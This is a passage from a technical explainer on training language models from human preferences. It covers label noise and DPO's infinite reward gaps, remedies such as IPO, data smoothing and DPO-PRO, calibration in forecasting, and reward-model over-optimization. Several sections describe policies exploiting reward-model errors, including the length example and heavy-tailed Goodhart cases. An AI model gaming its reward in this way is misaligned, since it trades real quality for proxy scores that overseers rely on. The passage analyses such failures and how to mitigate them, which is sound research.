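| 0.26 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.30 | 110% | no solution |

Guessing too low a flip rate corrects only part of the shrinkage, but a guess that is slightly too high can make the gap infinite. This happens first for pairs on which people nearly all agree. If the true preference is 99% and the true flip rate is 0.2, an assumed rate of 0.206 is enough. A developer unsure of the flip rate is therefore better off guessing low. Conservative DPO avoids infinite gaps because overestimating ε only makes its gaps smaller.

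A correct estimate of the average flip rate is not enough for robust DPO if the noise differs in form from what the method assumes. In Xu and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, where flips depended on features of each pair, robust DPO beat plain DPO with up to 30% of labels flipped. With 40% flipped, it ranked only 47.7% of pairs correctly, worse than both plain DPO and guessing.

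## Mistaking one noisy outcome for certainty

A label can accurately record one person's preference and still mislead about how many people share it. Suppose 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer asks one person at random. Even if that person answers sincerely and clicks the right button, so that the label is not flipped, the observed preference rate for A will be either 100% or, with a 40% chance, 0%. The difference between the true 60% and the observed rate is outcome noise, the chance element in a single result. Most preference datasets hold one vote per pair, so nearly all their observed rates are 0% or 100%.

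### Why one win cancels the KL penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO's target for the reward gap between two answers is the log-odds of the observed preference rate. That target is 0.41 at a rate of 60%, but it is infinite at 100%, which is the observed rate after a single comparison. Raising β, the penalty strength, normally keeps the policy closer to the reference because the gap is divided by β. An infinite gap stays infinite after the division, so DPO's ideal policy never gives the losing answer, however large β is.

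A few extra votes don't remove the problem. If 80% of people prefer A, three votes will all go to A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the observed rate is again 100%.

The log-odds scale also distorts preferences that fall short of certainty. Moving from 50% to 60% adds about the same reward as moving from 98% to 98.7%, so a policy can gain as much from slightly more agreement on an easy question as from a substantial improvement on a contested one.

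RLHF has the same infinite target in theory, but the problem is less severe in practice. Azar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which developers regularize. Regularization keeps its scores finite, even though infinite scores would fit the data best, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

### Aiming at a finite gap

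Their alternative, identity preference optimization or IPO, starts from a general objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed source of comparison answers μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, this is the objective of RLHF and DPO. IPO leaves the probability unchanged, so an answer's reward is its average chance of beating an answer from μ, written p(y ≻ μ), which cannot exceed 1.

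The exact solution from RLHF applies here too. Let h(y, y′) be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds between two answers:

$$h(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

For the best policy, h equals the difference in reward divided by β, or [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/β. Nobody knows those probabilities, so IPO puts the recorded vote in their place, as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Each vote enters the loss twice. With the winner listed first, the target for h is 1/β, and with the loser listed first it is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

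$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The target is therefore a finite gap of 1/(2β). Azar and colleagues prove that using votes instead of true probabilities leaves the best policy unchanged on average if both answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same source.

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, β is 0.5, and the true preference for A is 60%. After a single vote for A, DPO tends to 100% A, while IPO's target is h = 1, or 73% A. If the single vote goes to B instead, DPO tends to 0% A, while IPO still gives A 27% of the time. With enough votes to show the true 60%, DPO's target is h = ln(0.6/0.4)/0.5 ≈ 0.81, or 69% A. IPO's target is the average of 1 for the 60% of votes that favor A and −1 for the other 40%, which gives h = 0.2, or 55% A.

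Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems. In one, each pair of three answers was compared once. A beat B and C, and B beat C. Over 18,000 training steps and ten repetitions, DPO put all its probability on A at every penalty strength. IPO's result depended on β, as intended. At β = 0.5, its loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15%. The researchers left tests on language models to future work.

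IPO limits how strongly the policy favors one answer in every pair, even when the evidence for that answer is strong. In the two-answer example, a 90% preference for A gives a policy that chooses A 69% of the time. A 99% preference gives 73%, almost exactly what a single vote gives. Lowering β lets the policy favor A more strongly, but it also increases the effect of a single vote.

A fixed target can also leave the losing answer more likely than the winning one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens even at zero IPO loss if the reference policy favors the losing answer by more than 1/(2β) in log-odds. At β = 0.5, a threefold difference in probability is enough. Differences of that size are easy to find between long answers, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens.

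IPO also inherits a weakness from DPO. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, the loss depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not on how far each one drifts from the reference. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 10% and fall to 0.27% and 0.1%. Their ratio is close to the target of e (about 2.7), so the loss is almost zero, but nearly all of their probability has moved to answers that no rater compared.

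Researchers still use IPO despite these drawbacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its methods on IPO, partly because DPO's unbounded reward can outweigh the KL term and partly because IPO allows for circular preferences.

### Stopping before the gap grows

An infinite target does harm only if training gets near it, so the simplest remedy is to stop early. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) explains why this works with a small example. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The first answer has a 27% chance of losing that single comparison. If it loses, a reward model trained to completion scores the third answer infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on those scores always gives an answer whose true reward is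 0.

Zhu and colleagues prove, however, that after one training step from equal scores, each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first answer has beaten the second about 731 times and lost to it about 269 times, so even after its unlucky loss to the third answer, its total is around 461. The third answer's total is 1, so its single win doesn't yet put it ahead.

The same arithmetic shows a drawback of stopping training early. An answer with 60 wins and 40 losses scores 20, while one with ten wins and no losses scores 10, so the score depends on how often an answer was compared as well as how good it is. The number of training steps acts as an unintended regularizer, and its strength changes with the learning rate and dataset size.

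### Letting the labels soften

A soft label replaces "A won" with a probability that A is better, which makes the optimal gap between the scores of A and B finite. Conservative DPO does this for every pair through label smoothing, but the restraint is weak. With β at 0.5 and a label of 0.9, the policy still chooses A over B 98.8% of the time. Label smoothing also softens a label based on one vote as much as one based on a well-established preference.

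Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to tell the two apart. After each pass through the data, the method updates the model from the labels and then updates each label from the model:

$$\text{label}_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\text{label}_t + \eta\,\sigma\big(r_t(A)-r_t(B)\big)$$

The rate η controls how fast the labels move. On a pair with many comparisons, the reward model learns much faster than the labels change, and its gap approaches the observed win rate. On a pair with few comparisons, the labels move toward the model's prediction while that prediction is still close to an even split. With η at 0.7, a label of 1 on such a pair falls to about 0.65 after one pass and 0.55 after two, which leaves little for the model to learn.

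In Zhu and colleagues' equations, the only resting point is a gap of zero with every label at one half, so a process that runs forever erases well-established preferences too. Their guarantee applies after the model has had time to learn but before the labels have moved much. Developers therefore still have to stop training, though data smoothing gives them a wider window in which to do so.

Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 answers, using a single random seed. Ordinary training overfit, while the loss with data smoothing fell until it leveled off. A rival method that subtracts a penalty from the rewards of rarely compared answers also overfit, possibly because the rewards had no upper limit and a finite penalty doesn't change an infinite reward.

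They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while models trained with data smoothing kept improving. Next, they trained a policy on the best checkpoint (saved version) of each reward model. The policy's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the smoothed one. Since using the best checkpoint amounts to early stopping, this is evidence against relying on early stopping alone.

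Two details weaken the case for data smoothing. The language-model tests used η = 0.7, which is far too fast for the guarantee to apply. The researchers also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint after each pass, because a bad batch of updated labels could harm the model. Some of the improvement may come from that checkpointing.

### Asking again

The most direct remedy for relying on a single label is to collect several labels for the same pair. This works best on close calls. If the true preference is 60%, five raters agree unanimously only 9% of the time, so the observed rate usually falls between 0 and 1. At 90%, they are unanimous 59% of the time, and unanimous votes again imply an infinite reward gap. Five votes on one pair also cost as much as one vote on each of five pairs, which would have taught the model about more prompts. Extra votes help only if the model uses them,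 which Zhang and colleagues' reward models largely failed to do.

Labelers can also indicate the strength of a preference without more votes on the same pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing a labeler two preference pairs and asking which preference is stronger. Training then pushes the reward gap between the two answers to be larger for the stronger preference than for the weaker one. With Llama-3.2-3B and comparisons derived from AI scores, one version of the method ranked held-out pairs correctly about 8 percentage points more often than the nearest alternative. A second version produced better answers but ranked pairs less accurately. The researchers tested only the second version with strength judgments supplied directly by a language model, and it improved the answers but not the ranking accuracy.

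Their method separates strong preferences from weak ones, but the target is still infinite because the loss keeps falling as the gap on the stronger pair grows. They also had to cap the gap they borrowed from the weaker pair, because training became unstable without the cap.

### A charge for overconfidence

DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a soft score q for each pair, such as the share of votes for A. It then supposes that q is wrong in whichever direction hurts the model most. An imaginary adversary may shift it by up to

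$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where ρ sets how much doubt to allow. If the model favors A, the adversary lowers q, and if the model favors B, it raises q. The effect is to add a penalty to the DPO loss equal to the shift times the size of the model's reward gap. The shift is largest for evenly split votes and disappears when q is 0 or 1.

With ρ at 0.1 and q at 0.6, the shift is 0.155, which is larger than A's lead, so the best policy treats the pair as a tie. By the same formula, any score between about 35% and 65% counts as a tie. The table gives the share of A answers under each method's ideal policy, for an even reference policy and a β of 0.5.

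| Observed preference for A | DPO | Label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | IPO | DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 66% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 95% | 69% | 94% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 98.6% | 73% | 99.8% |
| 100% (such as one vote) | 100% | 98.8% | 73% | 100% |

With a single vote (the bottom row), the shift is zero and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest smoothing such labels first, or getting soft scores from several raters, a reward model or repeated queries to an AI judge. But repeated queries measure how consistent the judge is, and it can be consistently wrong.

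Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the true preferences, and they mixed in the opposite preference at a rate of 0%, 30% or 60%. They report that DPO-PRO beat the alternatives on the reward-model metrics at every noise level, but their own figures contradict this at 30%. The win rates below are measured against the dataset's preferred answers, and those for DPO-PRO use the best of three settings of ρ. DrDPO is an earlier method that guards against errors in the whole dataset, including the prompts and answers.

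| Opposite preference mixed in | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 24.1% |

When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, DPO-PRO did worse than both alternatives without noise and at 30% noise, and better only at 60%. The result at 60% is less impressive than it looks, because at that level the average label favors the wrong answer and every soft score falls between 40% and 60%. With ρ at 0.1, DPO-PRO treats all of these scores as ties, so its ideal policy is the starting model, and it did well by not learning from the labels.

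On a second task, models wrote rules for deciding which mothers an Indian health program should call. An AI judge judged each of 9,500 pairs ten times. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and plain DPO won 55.0%. At 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. Noisier labels should not nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so chance variation between training runs may account for much of the gap between the methods at both noise levels.

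### Forecasts scored on a single event

Real events such as elections and football matches pose the same problem, and they also can't be rerun to see how often they would turn out differently. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) trains a language model to forecast such events. The model reads a yes-or-no question with some news headlines and gives a probability p that the answer is yes. Once the event resolves, y is 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the model's penalty is the Brier score, (p − y)².

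The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is p*, the expected penalty is

$$p^*(1-p)^2 + (1-p^*)\,p^2 = (p-p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*)$$

The first term is zero only when p equals p*. The second is outcome noise, which no forecaster can reduce. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 50% has 0.25 and a forecast of 100% has 0.30. On any one event, the forecast of 100% will probably look best, since its penalty is zero 70% of the time. It does worst on average because each miss adds a penalty of 1. A reward for merely being right does not penalize confident misses more than other misses. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that such a reward targets accuracy and can be expected to make a model overconfident.

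DPO's loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a proper rule is not enough by itself to prevent false certainty. Training must also average over repeated outcomes or many similar cases, which may not happen if the model can memorize individual cases. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed the model each question once, in chronological order. They found that further passes caused severe overfitting, because the model in effect learned what had happened. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a later training recipe, makes two passes over 1,024 questions and reports that most of the improvement comes in the first, which suggests that a second pass more often adds little than does serious damage.

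The training algorithm can also undo the scoring rule's incentive for honest forecasts. GRPO, a popular method, samples several forecasts for the same question, subtracts their average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose it samples forecasts of 70% and 90% for an event with a 70% chance. If the event happens, 90% scores better by 0.08. If it doesn't, 70% scores better by 0.32. Weighted by their probabilities, these advantages are 0.056 and 0.096, so the honest forecast of 70% scores better on average. But with two samples, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The 90% forecast then gets +1 seven times out of ten, and training moves toward overconfidence.

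Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, using a logarithmic scoring rule on simulated questions and real gene-editing experiments. On the gene-editing experiments, calibration error (the average distance between the forecast probability and how often the event occurs) was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was about the same either way (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

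Turtel and colleagues removed the division in one version of their training and used ReMax in another. ReMax subtracts a learned baseline from the reward. They started from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, later adding 100,000 that a language model generated from sources such as news articles. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved, and the researchers used another model to screen out headlines that revealed the result.

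With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-sentence. Penalties for nonsense and for missing explanations reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. The table below shows the final results, with lower numbers better in both columns.

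| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the starting model and the market. The ReMax model beat o1, a much larger model that was among the leading ones at the time, by a small but statistically significant margin. GRPO without the division did not beat o1 by a significant margin. It is unclear how much the larger dataset helped, because ReMax had already scored 0.199 with 10,000 questions, and combining seven forecasts also contributed to the improvement to 0.190.

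In a simulation that bet on every test question, the ReMax model made $52 on stakes of $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, the model did no better than chance.

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. Rewarding the model according to who won didn't work, because a single result was too noisy and training on it corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced the result with the share of past teams that had won from a similar position, and kept the training signal away from the reasoning. The model then became as well calibrated as the betting market when it answered without written reasoning.

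This has the same effect as repeated labeling, and it depends on having many comparable games. A simple table of past results reached the same Brier score as the trained model, but no such table exists for one-off events. Developers could instead reward agreement with market prices, which *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes as trading variance for bias. A price is less noisy than a single outcome, but a model trained to match prices also learns the market's mistakes.

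## A reward model pushed beyond its training data

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it overrates some answers and underrates others. Training a policy on its scores makes the overrated answers more common. The learned reward and true quality usually rise together at first, and over-optimization begins when the learned reward keeps rising but true quality does not.

Finding that point with human raters would take an enormous number of judgments, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of the raters. (This is a different Gao from the one who measured the effect of flipped labels.) Most later research on over-optimization copies their design.

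### A "gold" model in place of people

InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, stood in for human labelers. The researchers called it the gold model and defined its scores as true quality. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the quality of the resulting answers.

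They optimized against the proxy using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. This leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning changes it. For both methods, they measured the distance from the starting policy by KL divergence, the quantity used in the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about ln n − 1, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

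With d as the square root of the KL, these formulas fit the gold score, measured from its starting level:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α sets the initial climb, and β (which is not the penalty strength here) sets how soon the curve turns down. Both values differ between the two methods. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

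Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data gave a large improvement, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

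Two findings complicate the use of KL as a safety limit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the two methods need different KL budgets. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping, making training settle earlier on the same curve without raising the gold score available at a given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

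Because the gold model defines quality, the experiment also can't show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want, as they did before OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update.

### How selection favors errors

Some loss occurs even when the reward model's errors are random. Suppose that an answer's true value and the reward model's error are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top answer of 100 has an average score about 3.5 units above the mean. True value accounts for half the variance in the scores, so the answer's true value is on average only half as far above the mean, at about 1.8 units.

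If the error's standard deviation is 3, the best-scoring answer scores 7.9 units above average. True value now accounts for only a tenth of the variance in scores, so the answer is actually 0.8 units above average. The top score rises as the reward model becomes less accurate. A perfect reward model would have found an answer 2.5 units above average.

More selection still helps in this example. With an error of standard deviation 1, the true quality of the best-scoring of 10,000 answers is 2.7 above average. Independent normal errors therefore explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but not why it eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and suggest length as an example.

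Suppose the true value of an answer that is L hundred words long is L − L²/8. Value rises up to 400 words, then falls, returning to zero at 800. All the training answers have between 100 and 300 words, and the reward model can only learn a straight line. Longer answers are always better in that range, so it learns that every extra hundred words adds about 0.5. A policy trained on this reward writes longer and longer answers, and their scores keep rising even after they pass 400 words and start getting worse.

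Optimization caused the distribution shift here, with the prompts and raters unchanged, because the reward was highest where there was no data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes this policy shift from prompt shift, in which users ask about things the training prompts did not cover. A developer can reduce prompt shift by collecting better prompts, but policy shift recurs in every training run.

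*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers. The reward model converges to the best fit on those answers, which is generally not the best fit on the answers the policy writes later. In the length example, the reward model would still fit a straight line after a million more answers of 100 to 300 words, though a model able to fit curves could have learned where the value peaks.

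### The same pattern on newer models

Gao and colleagues worked with models from the GPT-3 family, but over-optimization has persisted since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across model sizes and across RLHF, DPO and best-of-n selection. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its infinite reward gaps can also move a policy far from the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

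The 2022 experiment had not produced a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. In their simplified theory, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

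$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Whichever limit is lower caps the gain, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons should allow only about 2.3 more units of KL.

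Their experiments support such slow growth. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. A straight line in √(ln M), which grows by only 40% as M grows 500-fold, explained 97–99% of the variation in those scores. When they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them, the line still explained 95–96%. A line in ln M fit nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy, which could move further from the data.

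### When low error and low KL are not enough

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons and then rely on the KL penalty. Theory shows that both safeguards can fail.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. If a reward model's average error on the training distribution is low enough, low regret is guaranteed. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic training distributions on which a reward model can be that accurate and still produce a policy with high regret. The required accuracy depends on how often the training data covers the cases that matter.

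Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1 in 10,000 training answers. Its true value is −10, but the reward model gives it +10 and correctly gives every other answer 0. The average error is only 0.002, and a held-out test would probably miss the problem. A policy trained to maximize the score alone gives the bad answer every time. Adding a KL penalty with β = 1 multiplies the answer's original odds, also about 1 in 10,000, by e¹⁰ (about 22,000), so the policy still gives it 69% of the time. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy, even with regularized training.

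*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a low KL can guarantee a good result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive t. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, policies with so small a KL have almost no more of it than the starting policy.

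The proof builds such a policy by making extreme rewards slightly more common and leaving the other answers the same. If the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for large x, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward and raises the KL divergence by only 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds as much reward and raises the KL divergence by 0.0003. With standard normal rewards, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

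If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead raises true value without bound. Unlike the theorem about heavy tails, this one assumes independence, which real reward models probably violate. Because Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, Kwa and colleagues infer that either answers with large errors also tend to have low true value or OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails.

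Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, found mostly light ones. An automated search for high-scoring strings of text also did not find a way to raise the larger model's reward much at low KL. Giving the best string 1% of the time would require a KL of 13 and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The theorem shows that bad low-KL policies exist, but not that training finds them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out this failure, but when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, it also hides differences that matter. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

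Some developers clip extreme log-probability ratios when computing the penalty, to keep training stable. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* shows that clipping introduces a bias that more data does not remove. The bias is largest when the policy often gives answers with extreme ratios, which is when the penalty matters most.

### Several reward models instead of one

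If reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can show where the scores are unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. It combined each ensemble's scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple λ of the variance.

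Suppose all five models give one answer a 3, while four give another answer a 5 and the fifth gives it a 0. The second answer has the higher average, 4 to 3. The first wins if answers are ranked by their lowest score, 3 to 0, or by the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, 3 to 2. The last two rules are pessimistic because they score an answer below its average when the models disagree about it.

With a quarter of the labels deliberately flipped, best-of-n selection on the ensemble's average score still over-optimized, but neither pessimistic rule did, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than those of single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, pessimism only reduced over-optimization, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered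 quality considerably.

In the selection example, averaging an ensemble of nine reward models with independent errors of standard deviation 3 cuts the standard deviation of the error to 1, so the best-scoring of 100 answers is truly 1.8 above average instead of 0.8. But if all nine models share two thirds of the error variance, the true gain is only 0.93, and adding more models would never raise it above 0.95.

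*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a policy trained on an ensemble of reward models approaches the ideal policy as unbiased models are added. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches one that is optimal for the biased reward.

Shared errors are common in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles generalized better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues' did. Some exploits still worked on these ensembles because every member made the same mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on several evaluators' judgments of its solutions to grade-school math problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in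 training while the reward kept rising.

Disagreement among an ensemble's models can also be a poor predictor of error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes. In the length example, five straight-line models would all score 800 words higher than 400, so a penalty on disagreement would do little to stop the policy from increasing length.

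Ensembles also need more memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. Pessimism then needs less of both, but it still depends on the uncertainty estimate being high where the model is wrong.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that learn from a fixed dataset and then continue with reinforcement learning on their own answers. It reports that keeping the policy close to its reference in the first stage made it exploit reward errors more in the second, once it moved into unfamiliar territory. Developers tend to assume that this conservative training makes the second stage safer.

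### A steeper charge for rare answers

The heavy-tail construction works because KL charges for the logarithm of a change in probability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a version of DPO that adds a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the probability ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

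If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is about 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. A standard inequality limits the growth in average error to at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the error's variance under the reference policy. A small chi-squared divergence therefore rules out the exploit with the 1/x³ tail, whose variance is finite, but not one with an even heavier tail and infinite variance.

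The paper bounds the new method's regret in terms of how well the data covers a good policy's answers. With a well-chosen β, the bound's main terms grow with the square root of the coverage coefficient, which is roughly the average probability ratio between the good policy and the reference. If the good answers make up 1% of the reference policy's output, the coefficient is 100 and these terms are ten times as large as with full coverage. The penalty helps keep the policy from shifting toward rare answers that only look good, but it also makes excellent rare answers harder to reach.

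### New labels, or new weights for old ones

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers is the most direct remedy for policy shift. Gao and colleagues predict from their curve that if training covers the same total distance d in k equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold score will be βd log k higher than if it covers d in one step. By this formula, four rounds would make the peak four times as high and put it four times as far from the start. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers expect it to break down when the steps get very small.

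In the length example, fresh comparisons between answers of 500 and 600 words would give the reward model evidence that longer answers are worse in that range. But new labels cost money each time, carry over any bias the raters have, and do not remove the ordinary loss from selecting on noise.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's current answers without labeling them. In its tests, this sped up training and improved results on new prompts. Because those answers are unlabeled, the method has no direct evidence of whether people like them.

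Ackermann and colleagues also do without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy π is likely to write. The weight on a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where π_ref is the policy that wrote the pair. With enough data and a limit on the weights, the reward model converges to the best fit on the current policy's answers. As the policy in the length example approaches 300 words, the longest training answers come to dominate and the learned gain per hundred words falls from 0.5 toward 0.25, which is correct at that length. Reweighting can't reveal that the gain turns negative after 400 words, because no training answer is that long.

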